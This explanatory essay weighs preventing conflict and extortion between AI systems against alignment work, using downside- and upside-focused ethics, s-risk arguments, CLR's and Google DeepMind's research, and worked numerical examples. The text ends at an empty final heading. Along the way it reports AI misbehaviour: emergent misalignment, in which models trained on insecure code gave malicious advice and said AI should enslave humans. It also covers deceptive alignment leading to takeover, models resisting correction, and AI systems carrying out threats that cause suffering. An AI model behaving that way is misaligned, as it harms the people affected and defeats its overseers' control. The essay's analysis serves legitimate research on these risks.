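# How views on worst-case outcomes change the value of reducing conflict between AI systems

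## The two risks and how their importance is compared

AI conflict is harmful struggle between AI systems, or between groups of people acting through them, and includes war, extortion and threats that are carried out. Some people who try to improve the long-term future rank preventing AI conflict near the top of their priorities, and others rank it well below alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. They disagree partly about facts, such as how readily capable systems would fight, and partly about values, specifically how much a terrible outcome should count against a wonderful one.

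In a simple case, two powerful AI systems are dividing up the energy and raw materials of a region of space. System A works for a group that wants as large a share as it can get. System B works for people who care deeply about animals. A threatens to breed and mistreat vast numbers of animals unless B hands over half its share. To make the threat believable, A sets up machinery that will carry it out automatically if B refuses. B has a fixed policy of never yielding to such demands, so it refuses, the machinery starts, and the animals suffer. A has spent resources on something it didn't want, and the people B works for get the outcome they wanted least.

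A's demand was a threat, meaning a commitment to make things worse for another party, by that party's values, unless it concedes something. It becomes an executed threat if A follows through because B did not give in. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could bargain their way to a very good future, uses a similar story about two people, Alice and Bob, to contrast threats with trade. If Bob turns down a trade, he is where he would have been without the offer. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals, he loses resources if he pays and sees the animals harmed if he doesn't, so he would probably prefer a world without Alice.

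"Worse" needs a baseline, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* uses roughly what the threatener would have done if it were only pursuing its own aims. This baseline can be hard to settle. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion by this test if a pure egoist would have walked past, yet most people are better off with the law.

The same essay has a numerical example that helps explain why anybody would threaten something expensive. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000. If Bob thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press it, paying is cheaper for him. Now let Alice bind herself to press the button if he refuses. She gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so the threat is worth making whenever she expects him to pay more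 than one time in three. At even odds she makes $250 on average, and half the time Bob ends up with nothing. (This leaves out the effect on onlookers, which would more often than not count against the threatener.)

When Alice does press the button, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing, although each could have kept $10,000. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls conflict like this costly because there is another outcome that every party prefers. (AGIs, or artificial general intelligences, are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Costly conflict can arise when two sides make incompatible commitments. Each side binds itself before it knows what the other has committed to, as A and B did, and by the time they find out, neither can back down.

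### Conflict without misalignment, and misalignment without conflict

An AI system is intent-aligned, or aligned for short, if it tries to do what its overseers want. Alignment concerns one system and its overseers, and it leaves open what happens when those overseers compete with other people for the same thing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

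*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives an example. It is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing AI conflict. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and a war would do damage worth *c* to each side. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. A lottery with the same odds would give them *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each would be better off by *c*. They could even run the war in a simulator that both trust and accept the result. War is still possible if a perfectly obedient AI system runs each country's diplomacy and armed forces, because the loser of the lottery may have no reason to honour it, or the two governments may hold different views of *p* and have reasons to hide what they know.

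Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than this, for any outcome worse than the best available compromise between parties whose goals partly clash. Their definition includes a group of fishing boats emptying a lake. The dispute about priorities concerns only wars, extortion and threats that are carried out.

Misalignment can also occur without conflict. Suppose a single AI system outgrows all others and pursues a goal unrelated to what humans value. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor, 2018) describes how such a system could spread into space and turn what it finds into computers and other useful structures, because more resources help with almost any goal. Humans would lose control of the future, and perhaps their lives. The system would have no rival to fight, but it could still cause suffering on a huge scale if the programs that do its work can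 suffer or if it runs detailed simulations of evolution for research. Philosophers dispute whether software can feel anything. If it can, this would be incidental suffering, which is a by-product of some other aim and which nobody wants or threatens.

The two risks can also combine. Gloor considers an aligned AI that shares the world with unaligned competitors, who threaten to do things that are bad by human values unless it gives up its resources. Such threats would not work on an AI indifferent to suffering. He also worries about a "near miss", an AI system whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that may produce very bad outcomes. For instance, an attempt to fill the world with happy minds could instead fill it with minds that are not happy.

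### Risks of astronomical suffering

Much of the concern about executed threats comes from people who study s-risks, or suffering risks. An s-risk is a risk of events that would cause a large amount of suffering relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the probability-weighted average across possible futures, counting only suffering that people alive now or their successors might influence. By this standard, a dreadful disaster confined to Earth might not count as an s-risk if the future may hold vastly more minds than Earth does today.

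A future can include an s-risk even if many people would judge that future to be very good overall. Gloor gives the example of an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. The lone AI's suffering programs would be an incidental s-risk. Carrying out a threat to create suffering would be an agential s-risk, because an agent causes the suffering on purpose, even if only as a tactic. Natural s-risks need no agent. For example, wild animals on other planets might suffer as they do on Earth. AI conflict is therefore one source of s-risks among several, and a war between AI systems that killed everyone quickly might not be an s-risk.

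### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give primary or special importance to preventing suffering. Gloor instead sorts moral views by what they recommend in practice. Downside-focused views mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely, while upside-focused views put most weight on achieving a very good, very large future. Most suffering-focused views are downside-focused, and so are some views concerned chiefly with inequality or violations of rights.

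He illustrates the difference with four scenarios, all of which last equally long:

- **Business as usual.** Suffering stays on Earth and life continues as it is now, with extreme poverty, disease, factory farms, and wild animals that mostly die young.
- **Astronomical suffering.** Civilisation spreads through space and creates an enormous population with little or no happiness. Nine in ten suffer at medium intensity, and the rest suffer strongly or unbearably.
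- **Small paradise.** Suffering ends, and everyone is always happy, at times far beyond anything possible today, but all of this stays on Earth.
- **Astronomical paradise.** The same happy life fills as many galaxies as civilisation can reach.

Nearly everyone would rank these scenarios in a similar order, but views differ on how much better each scenario is than the next. On a downside-focused view, the largest gap is between astronomical suffering and everything else. On an upside-focused view, it is between astronomical paradise and everything else, and small paradise may not even seem especially good because it leaves almost the whole universe empty. Some views fall between these two. Someone with a weakly downside-focused view may see a large gain in going from small to astronomical paradise, but a smaller one than in escaping astronomical suffering.

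People disagree more about a flawed paradise, in which 1% of lives are constant misery. On upside-focused views, it is close in value to astronomical paradise. On a weakly downside-focused view, it is about as good as business as usual, and on a strongly downside-focused view, its value is well towards that of astronomical suffering.

Whether a view is downside-focused depends on beliefs about the world as well as on values. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally will still be downside-focused if they think that terrible futures are likely and preventable while paradise is nearly out of reach. Gloor estimates that a realistic version of astronomical paradise, which may contain some suffering, is about 40 times less likely than all space-faring futures with much less happiness combined. Someone who shares his values but thinks space settlement would probably lead to paradise could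 see more to gain from securing it than from preventing terrible futures. People who care only about those already alive would usually count as downside-focused, but their view could become upside-focused if people living today could realistically have very long and very happy lives.

For some views, no plausible fact would change the label. A view that values keeping conscious life going above everything else, however well or badly that life goes, is upside-focused under almost any forecast. For many other views, the label depends on both the forecast and the exchange rate, which is the number of units of the best use of resources needed to offset one unit of the worst.

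### The rule for comparing priorities

Gloor treats work as exceptionally good or bad when it moves probability across the widest gap. As a formula, the value of a piece of work is

*value = probability shifted × (value of the new outcome − value of the old one).*

His example shows how lopsided the result can be. In it, 10% of futures are business as usual and another 10% contain astronomical suffering. One project turns every business-as-usual future into a paradise without suffering. A second moves one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual. If astronomical suffering contains, say, a million times the suffering of business as usual, the first project removes 0.1 units of expected suffering and the second removes about 10,000.

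That calculation counts suffering alone. To compare whole moral views, the good has to go into the sum too. Here are two invented sets of scores, with business as usual at zero:

| View | Astronomical suffering | Business as usual | Small paradise | Astronomical paradise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-focused | −20 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Downside-focused | −100 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Moving one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual is worth 0.2 on the upside-focused scores and 1 on the downside-focused scores. Moving one point from business as usual to astronomical paradise is worth 1 on the upside-focused scores and 0.1 on the downside-focused scores. The two people agree on the order of all four outcomes and on the size of the shift, but they rank the projects in opposite order.

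Real work often shifts probability to several outcomes at once, and its value is the sum of the gains and losses. Alignment research might take one point of probability away from futures run by a lone unaligned AI, which for simplicity both people score at zero. If 95% of that point goes to astronomical paradise and 5% to near misses as bad as astronomical suffering, the work is worth 0.94 on the upside-focused scores, barely less than if there were no near misses. On the downside-focused scores it is worth 0.045, less than half of what it would be without near misses, and it becomes harmful once near misses take more than about 9% of the point. These results depend partly on the score of zero for unaligned AI. Gloor expects unaligned AI to cause a great deal of incidental suffering, and a negative score for those futures would make alignment research look better on both views.

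Conflict and misalignment can each involve either gap. A war between AI systems could destroy a future that was heading for paradise, and a lone unaligned AI could fill its territory with suffering. Which outcomes each risk makes more likely, and which it makes less likely, has to be argued case by case.

This report assumes that the same amount of effort can change the probability of either risk by the same amount. Real projects surely differ in this, but the assumption isolates how much each change is worth. No project can reduce a risk by more than its total probability, so a one-in-a-thousand risk cannot be reduced by a full percentage point.

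## The suffering-focused case for putting AI conflict near the top

People who rank AI conflict near the top usually start from the claim that very few goals would give an AI system a reason to create suffering. A system built to prove theorems or collect energy gains nothing from another being's pain. DiGiovanni argues that most goals an AI could end up with are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures would not produce an AI that aims to increase it. An AI with indifferent goals might still kill people who are in its way, or run programs that happen to suffer, but it would have no reason to cause more harm than its work required.

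A threatener does have a reason to threaten suffering if its target cares about suffering. A threat works by tying refusal to an outcome the target wants to avoid, and that outcome depends on the target's values. In the earlier example, System A threatened animals because System B works for people who care about animals. If B had cared only about producing steel, A would have threatened to wreck steelworks. A has no interest in suffering in either case. It threatens whatever B most wants to avoid, and if B cares about suffering, that will often be the kind of suffering B finds hardest to accept.

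If B refuses and A carries out its threat, a capable system will have brought about an outcome it designed to be terrible by the standards of people who care about suffering. Suffering that is a by-product of some other goal isn't designed this way. A farmer who packs hens into cages wants cheap eggs, and would accept contented hens at the same price. Because executed threats are designed to be terrible, they could account for a large share of expected suffering even if they are rare.

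Treating AI conflict as a priority requires further premises. DiGiovanni lists three behind the general case for reducing s-risks: people should try to influence the long-term future and can do so predictably, reducing intense suffering is among the most important things they could do there, and the best way to reduce it is to prevent the worst plausible outcomes. Rare threats matter because of the third premise, which DiGiovanni supports partly by arguing that a richer and more capable civilisation would probably get rid of poverty and congenital disease without help from altruists today. The universe also seems to contain little suffering compared with what it could hold, so suffering has far more room to increase than to decrease.

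The moral premise can be stronger or weaker. On some suffering-focused views, a large enough good can make up for an increase in suffering, while on a lexical view nothing can make up for an increase in certain kinds of suffering. Others hold that creating a miserable life is bad and creating a happy one is at best neutral. DiGiovanni adds that someone unsure which moral view is right might still favour reducing s-risks, since most views count severe suffering as bad but differ on what is good. Moral uncertainty can also support preventing extinction, so that people survive to think further about ethics. DiGiovanni replies that futures with s-risks also tend to be ones in which human values have lost control.

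DiGiovanni appeals to persistent states to answer the common doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead. Once the world entered such a state, it would not leave for a very long time. An AI that defeated its rivals and protected its goals from change could create one. Someone trying to prevent s-risks would then need to predict which state the world was about to enter, and could ignore much of what happened afterwards. It would still be hard to tell which states are dangerous.

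### How CLR has stated the argument

CLR made the argument central to its work in 2019, when it introduced Clifton's research agenda on cooperation and conflict. It wrote that strategic threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people with AI help, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". It cited the Cold War as an example of how strategic threats had already endangered civilisation. At the time, CLR also supported work on hatred, sadism and concern for digital minds, which it left out of the agenda.

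In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a later plan for experiments at CLR, Taylor wrote more narrowly that CLR was mainly worried about "the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced agentic AI systems". She proposed looking for properties that would make an AI system more likely to start or escalate such a conflict. Some are tendencies, such as making large threats or punishing wrongdoers disproportionately. Others are preferences, such as spite, vengefulness and a taste for risk. Spite is a preference for frustrating what others want, and vengefulness is spite towards those who seem to have harmed the system. A taste for risk matters because a fight usually widens the range of what a party could win or lose. A system could also be dangerous because it lacks a skill, such as finding a deal that benefits both sides.

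Taylor thought this work would make the most difference in systems that are not fully aligned. An aligned system would probably remove a dangerous trait that its operators disliked, and operators who liked the trait would be unlikely to adopt a method for suppressing it.

### Other sources of astronomical suffering

Where AI conflict should rank depends on what else could cause suffering on this scale. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides the possible causes into incidental, agential and natural, the same categories DiGiovanni uses.

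Baumann describes several motives for incidental suffering. One is cheap production, as in factory farming. Animals evolved to learn from pain, so future engineers might find that artificial minds learn faster with something similar. Another is information, since an AI might simulate large numbers of minds to study human psychology or predict what a rival will do. A third is entertainment. People have enjoyed gladiator fights and public executions, and today's violent video games would cause harm if their characters could feel.

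Baumann begins his discussion of agential s-risks with sadism, hatred of outsiders and the desire for revenge. He treats threats as one possible result of an escalating conflict, when one side tries to force the other to yield by threatening the worst outcome it can bring about. War can also add to suffering because combatants may themselves suffer, and because fighting tends to strengthen hatred and cruelty on both sides.

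Baumann worries less about natural s-risks, because nothing yet observed suggests that life like Earth's wild animals is common elsewhere.

Gloor names six historical causes of large-scale suffering: Darwinian competition, economic competition and failures of coordination, hatred of outgroups, indifference, conflict, and sadism. His example of conflict is the suffering of a population during or after a siege, where attackers sometimes promised that surrender would spare civilians from torture. That promise is an implicit threat of the kind CLR fears, so such threats have precedents, though on a far smaller scale.

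| Source | Why suffering occurs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental suffering | It is a by-product of production, research or entertainment | Useful minds can suffer, and sparing them costs something |
| Malevolence, hatred and revenge | Somebody wants others to suffer | Such people or AI systems gain lasting power |
| Executed threats | Somebody demands a concession and doesn't get it | The target cares about suffering and has something to give up |
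| Near misses | An AI's goals concern minds but contain an error | Alignment almost succeeds |
| Natural suffering | Nobody intervenes | Animals or similar beings live on many planets |

These sources can overlap. A spiteful AI might make threats for gain and then carry them out eagerly. A near miss could produce an AI that cares about suffering in a distorted way, and rivals could threaten it because it cares.

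### Whether executed threats outweigh incidental suffering

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that suffering somebody designed makes up a large share of all expected suffering. Baumann calls the distribution of expected future suffering an open question. He adds that the scenarios he describes might together make up a small fraction of s-risks, because the main ones may be ones nobody has thought of.

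A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on guesses. The expected suffering from a source is its probability, times the share of resources that goes into it, times the suffering produced per unit of resources. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems indifferent to suffering settle space in 20% of futures and spend 0.1% of their resources on programs that suffer, while executed threats cause suffering in 0.1% of futures and take up 1% of resources in those futures. If suffering per unit were equal, expected incidental suffering would be 20 times larger. Threats would cause more expected suffering only if systems that aimed at suffering produced more than 20 times as much per unit. If the indifferent systems spent 5% of their resources on suffering programs, that threshold would rise to 1,000 times.

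A large gap of this kind is plausible, because a program made to suffer would use all its resources for that, while a program that does useful work spends most of its resources on the work and suffers only to the extent that suffering helps or nobody bothered to prevent it. Doubts about machine consciousness also weaken the case for worrying about incidental suffering more than the case for worrying about threats. Incidental suffering on computers requires that the programs an AI finds useful can also feel, but an AI making threats can choose its victims. If B doubts that software feels anything, A can breed animals to suffer instead.

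However, incidental suffering could also be very common. Gloor thinks that an AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to its goals. DiGiovanni says this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default if it is easy to design useful minds that hardly suffer, but that some agents will not make the effort if it is hard.

Another problem with the calculation is that it treats the amount of suffering in a threat as if it depended only on what the threatener can produce, when it also depends on what the threatener demands. In the example of Alice's button, Bob gives in if the harm times the chance that Alice follows through is greater than her demand, so the threatened harm only has to exceed her demand divided by that chance.

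Suppose that other systems will cause 100 units of incidental suffering, and that B could prevent 10 of them with the resources A demands. If B thinks A has a 50% chance of following through, A must threaten a little over 20 units. If B is right about that chance and refuses, the expected harm is a little over 10 units, about what B would have lost by giving in. B keeps its resources and prevents 10 units elsewhere, which leaves 90 units of incidental suffering. So even if every future contained such a refused threat, incidental suffering would be almost nine times larger. More efficient ways of causing suffering wouldn't change this, since A could cause the same amount with fewer resources and keep the rest.

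This result assumes that B cares only about suffering and that A threatens no more than it needs to. If B also wants to create happy lives, the same resources may be worth much more to it than 10 units of prevented suffering, and A would have to threaten correspondingly more. A might also threaten far more than the minimum because it misjudges B, wants a safety margin or is spiteful. Several of the properties on Taylor's list are dangerous for this reason. A spiteful threatener may not try to limit the resources its threat requires, as a purely strategic one would.

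Threats to cause suffering also work only if somebody cares about suffering. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, a question on an online forum, raises the possibility that everyone who cares about suffering is gone, which would rule out s-risks from conflict. An AI that had eliminated all such people could still run programs that suffer.

The argument from motive is therefore a good reason to expect an executed threat to be exceptionally bad for its scale. It is a much weaker reason to think that such threats account for most of the expected suffering. To believe that, one has to expect large stakes, targets with a lot to lose, and threateners that do more harm than their strategy requires. A suffering-focused person who doubts this could still put conflict near the top, since a source of suffering need not exceed all the others to deserve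 a great deal of work.

### Disagreements among people who want to reduce s-risks

Baumann is wary of building priorities around any one scenario. A vivid example can seem more typical than it is, and he thinks s-risks may come from many different sources. He therefore looks for risk factors, conditions that make many kinds of s-risk more likely or more severe. One, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, is a world where powerful groups have sharply different values and don't understand one another's. A dominant group might then ignore everyone else's moral concerns. Another is inadequate security, including cases where each group can defend its own territory but nobody can stop it from causing suffering there.

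Both conditions are relevant to conflict, but work on them would differ from research on how AI systems bargain. Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst*, announced in 2022 in *New book on s-risks*, treats moral advocacy, politics and emerging technologies as separate ways to reduce s-risks.

DiGiovanni sees merit in both narrow and broad projects. A narrow project changes fewer things, so it has fewer ways to backfire, while a broad one depends less on a particular prediction about the future. The narrow projects he considers most robust include designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict, preventing near misses, some work on decision theory, and improving coordination and security at AI companies. He considers research on cooperation between AI systems more robust than alignment research for reducing s-risks, partly because alignment could raise the risk of near misses.

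The argument about threats complicates efforts to spread concern for suffering. If this concern were more common among powerful agents, more of them would try to prevent suffering, and indifferent systems might agree to cause less of it in trades with them. But anyone willing to threaten suffering would also have more targets. DiGiovanni cautions that widening the range of beings people care about may not be reliably positive.

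Gloor gave AI policy and strategy particular weight. He thought careful, cooperative development without arms races would be exceptionally good on all moral views, and advised people with the right skills to make it a very high priority. He also thought foundational research on bargaining and decision theory could be highly effective. He differs from CLR mostly in emphasis, since an arms race could make war between AI systems more likely and each system less safe.

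Better bargaining can help two parties who would both prefer that a threat not be carried out. It helps much less when one of them wants the suffering to happen, although the other might still be able to offer something in exchange for stopping it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, which focuses on malevolence and ideological fanaticism, gives the example of the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that the sight of hell's torments would make the saints happier forever. Someone with this outlook would regard the suffering of the damned as a good thing, not as a way to obtain a concession.

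The best division of effort between threats and malice depends on which is more common among agents that gain great power. DiGiovanni notes research linking sadism with psychopathy, narcissism and a manipulative personality, which suggests that sadists may be unusually inclined to seek power. Retributive feelings are much more widespread than sadism and have appeared throughout history, so they may be more likely to last. AI training might also produce malice, either by rewarding behaviour that harms rivals or by teaching a system to imitate vengeful people.

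### CLR's work since 2025

The Center on Long-Term Risk now divides its research between malice and bargaining. Its *2025 Plans* still called conflict a major risk factor for s-risks, but named several candidates for the main experimental programme, including studying how AI systems behave in long negotiations, studying personas (the characters and preferences that a language model shows across many situations), and finding ways for AI assistants to contribute to research on strategy.

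The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to work on malicious personas, which its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes as an alignment failure of special concern for s-risks. Much of the work concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour far more widely than its developers intended. In the original experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. CLR's *Research* page describes how the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. CLR has also studied whether training on zero-sum games could make a model spiteful.

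According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had decided by mid-2026 to narrow this programme to malevolent personas. The work covers more than one source of s-risk, because a malevolent AI might create suffering even without a rival, and in a dispute it might make larger threats and carry them out more readily.

The other half of the research concerns safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, favours them because they can make conflict less harmful without giving either side more bargaining power or requiring the two to agree on what is fair. But agents may not adopt them, because an AI system or the people directing it could make an early commitment that rules them out.

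CLR discussed proposals for AI companies with outside experts in February 2026 and published the agenda in April. It is now testing whether AI models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, clarifying the theory, and building a benchmark of how well models reason about the subject. Its research page also lists DiGiovanni's plans to continue the programme in 2027. CLR expects to spend significant time on these plans but says it would not be surprised if its priorities changed.

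CLR puts more effort into personas than into SPIs. Of the eight research fellows who joined in summer 2026, six worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on broader questions about s-risks. CLR's research page lists 15 publications for 2026, nine on personas and six on SPIs. CLR attributes slow progress on SPIs to its very limited capacity, and it started a four-week course in August to find more people for the work.

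These numbers are a poor guide to how CLR ranks the risks. CLR wanted an experimental programme that outsiders could easily understand and that would help it work with AI companies, and experiments on existing models suit those aims better than bargaining theory. In its 2025 review, CLR still described its research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems.

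Staff who know the argument well can still disagree about its importance. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she was leaving CLR, where she had been interim research director, to join Forethought. She expected to do more good by working on other priorities for the long-term future, and attributed this judgement largely to her ethics, which are not suffering-focused.

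## The case for putting alignment first

People whose ethics is not suffering-focused often start from how large the future could be. A civilisation from Earth could in principle reach roughly 10²² star systems. If happy lives there count as much as happy lives here, almost all potential value lies in that future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what this means for priorities in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. The waste in the title comes from delay in settling space, because stars meanwhile burn energy that could have supported good lives. But a permanent loss is far worse than a delay. Suppose a settled future would last a billion years. Starting a thousand years late loses a millionth of it, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation, 10,000 times as much. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom's conclusion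 that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing and are neutral about risk.

An existential risk threatens to prematurely end intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

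A takeover by a misaligned AI could be an existential catastrophe even if humans survived it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a superintelligent AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans around as people conserve giant pandas. On an upside-focused view, nearly all the value at stake is lost at the moment of takeover, so later events can't make the outcome much worse. Toby Ord's survey of existential risks, *The Precipice*, lists AI alignment as the highest priority.

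### Why a war may have little left to destroy

The conditional-value argument for working on alignment first applies to people with an upside-focused view. For them, a war between AIs is a great loss only if at least one side would have used its resources well, which requires alignment to have already succeeded somewhere. Suppose several misaligned AIs have taken over and go to war. One would use its resources to cover planets in steel structures, and another would use them to compute digits of pi. On an upside-focused view, the future is worth about zero whether one of them wins or they make peace, so preventing the war gains almost nothing.

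A formula from MacAskill and Assadi helps to make it exact. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if the world does avoid it. If an action raises *P* from *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K* from *K*₀ to *K*₁, and catastrophe counts as zero, expected value rises by

*(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).*

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Alignment work mostly affects the first. Preventing a war that would destroy part of a good future affects the second, which is proportional to the chance of reaching a good future.

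Let *a* be the probability that alignment succeeds, *V* the value of the future if it does, *w* the probability of a war, and *L* the fraction of *V* that a war would destroy. Suppose that misaligned futures are worth zero and that war is equally likely with or without alignment. The expected value of the future is *aV*(1 − *wL*). Raising the probability of alignment by one percentage point adds 0.01 × *V*(1 − *wL*), and lowering the probability of war by one percentage point adds 0.01 × *aVL*. If alignment has a 50% chance, war has a 10% chance, and a war would destroy half the value, the gain from alignment is 3.8 times as large as the gain from preventing war.

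The table shows this ratio for other values, keeping the chance of war at 10%.

| Chance that alignment succeeds | War destroys 10% of the value | War destroys half | War destroys everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Alignment is more valuable everywhere except in the bottom right corner, where the two are equal. Preventing war is more valuable only if alignment is likely to succeed and wars are likely and would destroy almost everything. With a 90% chance that alignment succeeds and a 30% chance of a war that destroys everything, the ratio falls to about 0.8.

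Someone with a suffering-focused view would object to scoring misaligned futures at zero. If AI systems at war carry out threats to create suffering, the result can be far worse than an empty future, so preventing the war is valuable even if no AI is aligned.

The assumption that war is equally likely in both kinds of future is also doubtful, and this one matters to an upside-focused person. A lone misaligned AI has no rival to fight. Suppose such an AI controls the world in half of all futures, and all wars happen in the other half, where alignment succeeded and several groups share power. Every war prevented then protects something valuable, and the ratio drops from 3.8 to 1.9. If wars happen mainly among misaligned AIs, the ratio rises instead. The ratio therefore depends on how much value is typically at stake when AI systems fight, and the overall chance that alignment succeeds is only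 a proxy for that.

### Shah's opinion of CLR's agenda

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, assessed Clifton's research agenda for CLR in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought the agenda made sense for people with a suffering-focused ethics that treats s-risks as far more important than existential risks. Like DiGiovanni, he thought AI systems would rarely have a reason to make anyone suffer, so he saw few plausible causes of s-risks. He thought the most likely were conflict and threats that are carried out.

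But for people who think s-risks are worse than existential risks, though not overwhelmingly so, he expected other technical safety research to do more good, because it can directly aim to prevent an amoral AI that doesn't care about people. He thought this failure was more likely and easier to work on with technical methods.

The second of these reasons is about tractability, which the comparisons here hold equal. The first matters because a project can take more away from a large risk than from a small one. If two projects each cut the risk they target by a tenth, the one aimed at a 20% risk removes two percentage points and the one aimed at a 1% risk removes a tenth of a point. Shah gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how lopsided he thought the comparison was.

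In an online discussion of the agenda, one commenter objected that parts of it are also relevant to the amoral AI Shah was worried about. Many alignment proposals keep a human involved in training or supervising the system, and for those it seems useful to know when people come to believe an AI's commitments. Shah still would not recommend working on those parts, because he thought them decidedly less valuable than the alternatives. But he agreed that he had made the agenda sound useless for anything except s-risks, and said he didn't believe that it was. He narrowed his comparison from "safety research" to "technical safety research", and added that the agenda could be quite important for strategy research, though he said he was far from an expert in that field.

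Another commenter questioned the claim that s-risks have few plausible causes, arguing that incidental suffering could be astronomical even if it took up only 0.01% of an intergalactic civilisation's resources. Shah replied that he should have referred to the biggest kinds of s-risk, which involve widespread optimisation for suffering.

In a second opinion in the newsletter, the contributor who summarised the agenda found it plausible that extortion could matter a lot for the worst outcomes, but worried more about AI systems that meet situations unlike their training and resist correction. The contributor was still excited about research on cooperation, which seemed useful under most value systems.

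Shah has since explained why he is fairly hopeful about alignment, in an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but doesn't expect it by default. He said developers may well accidentally train models to deceive, but on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month. He thinks a model would naturally learn from this to grab reward within that time, whereas taking over the world makes sense only for a system with much longer-term goals. He doesn't see the good behaviour of current models as much evidence either way, because the problems that worry him arise when a system is too capable for people to check its work.

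Optimism of this kind narrows the gap between the two priorities. Someone who reads it as a 90% chance of success would use the bottom row of the table, where alignment is ahead by a factor of about two if a war would destroy half the value. Shah named speeding up governance as one of the two things he would most want to work on if he had to change careers. He expected AI to accelerate technical safety research much more readily than the work of governments.

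### What Google DeepMind's approach covers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to avoid harms serious enough to significantly damage humanity. It distinguishes four areas of risk and addresses two.

| Area | What goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Addressed |
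| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | Addressed |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | Left out as much less likely to be severe |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact badly, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | Left out as hard for a developer to address |

The last two rows give different kinds of reasons. Shah and colleagues rank mistakes below misuse and misalignment, but they do not make that judgement about structural risks, which they call a much bigger category. They leave structural risks to future work because these often need new norms or institutions, and each may need its own approach. They add that better alignment methods would help governments too, because a regulator could then require AI systems to meet standards that are hard to write down precisely.

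AI conflict does not fit neatly into any one area. If two systems make incompatible commitments and end up at war, the cause is structural, since each would have been harmless without the other. But the paper also describes structural risks as harms that nobody intends and that develop slowly enough for people to react, while carrying out a threat is deliberate and may be quick. The threat would be misuse if a user made it through an AI against the developer's wishes, and misalignment if the AI made it knowing that its developer would object. It would be neither if a developer, or a government with its own AI, wanted the threat made, which could be true of System A in the earlier example.

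Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, a form of misalignment in which an AI has a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. The alignment-first argument is about this kind of takeover. They are unsure how likely it is, mainly because, when they wrote, nobody had seen a model form long-term goals through the kind of faulty generalisation they describe.

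Other researchers at the company think safety work focuses too much on single systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, so safety work must go beyond aligning individual agents. The paper proposes controlled markets in which agents trade with one another under audits, reputation systems and oversight. Sébastien Krier co-wrote both this paper and the earlier approach.

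Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call, with several partners, offering up to $10 million for research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which describes the same call, says that focusing only on the safety and alignment of individual models is "insufficient". That is a reason to fund multi-agent research alongside alignment, and someone who thinks misalignment is a much larger risk than conflict could agree with it. The call also covers many kinds of interaction between agents with different owners, most of which don't involve war or extortion.

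### Whether the future is all or nothing

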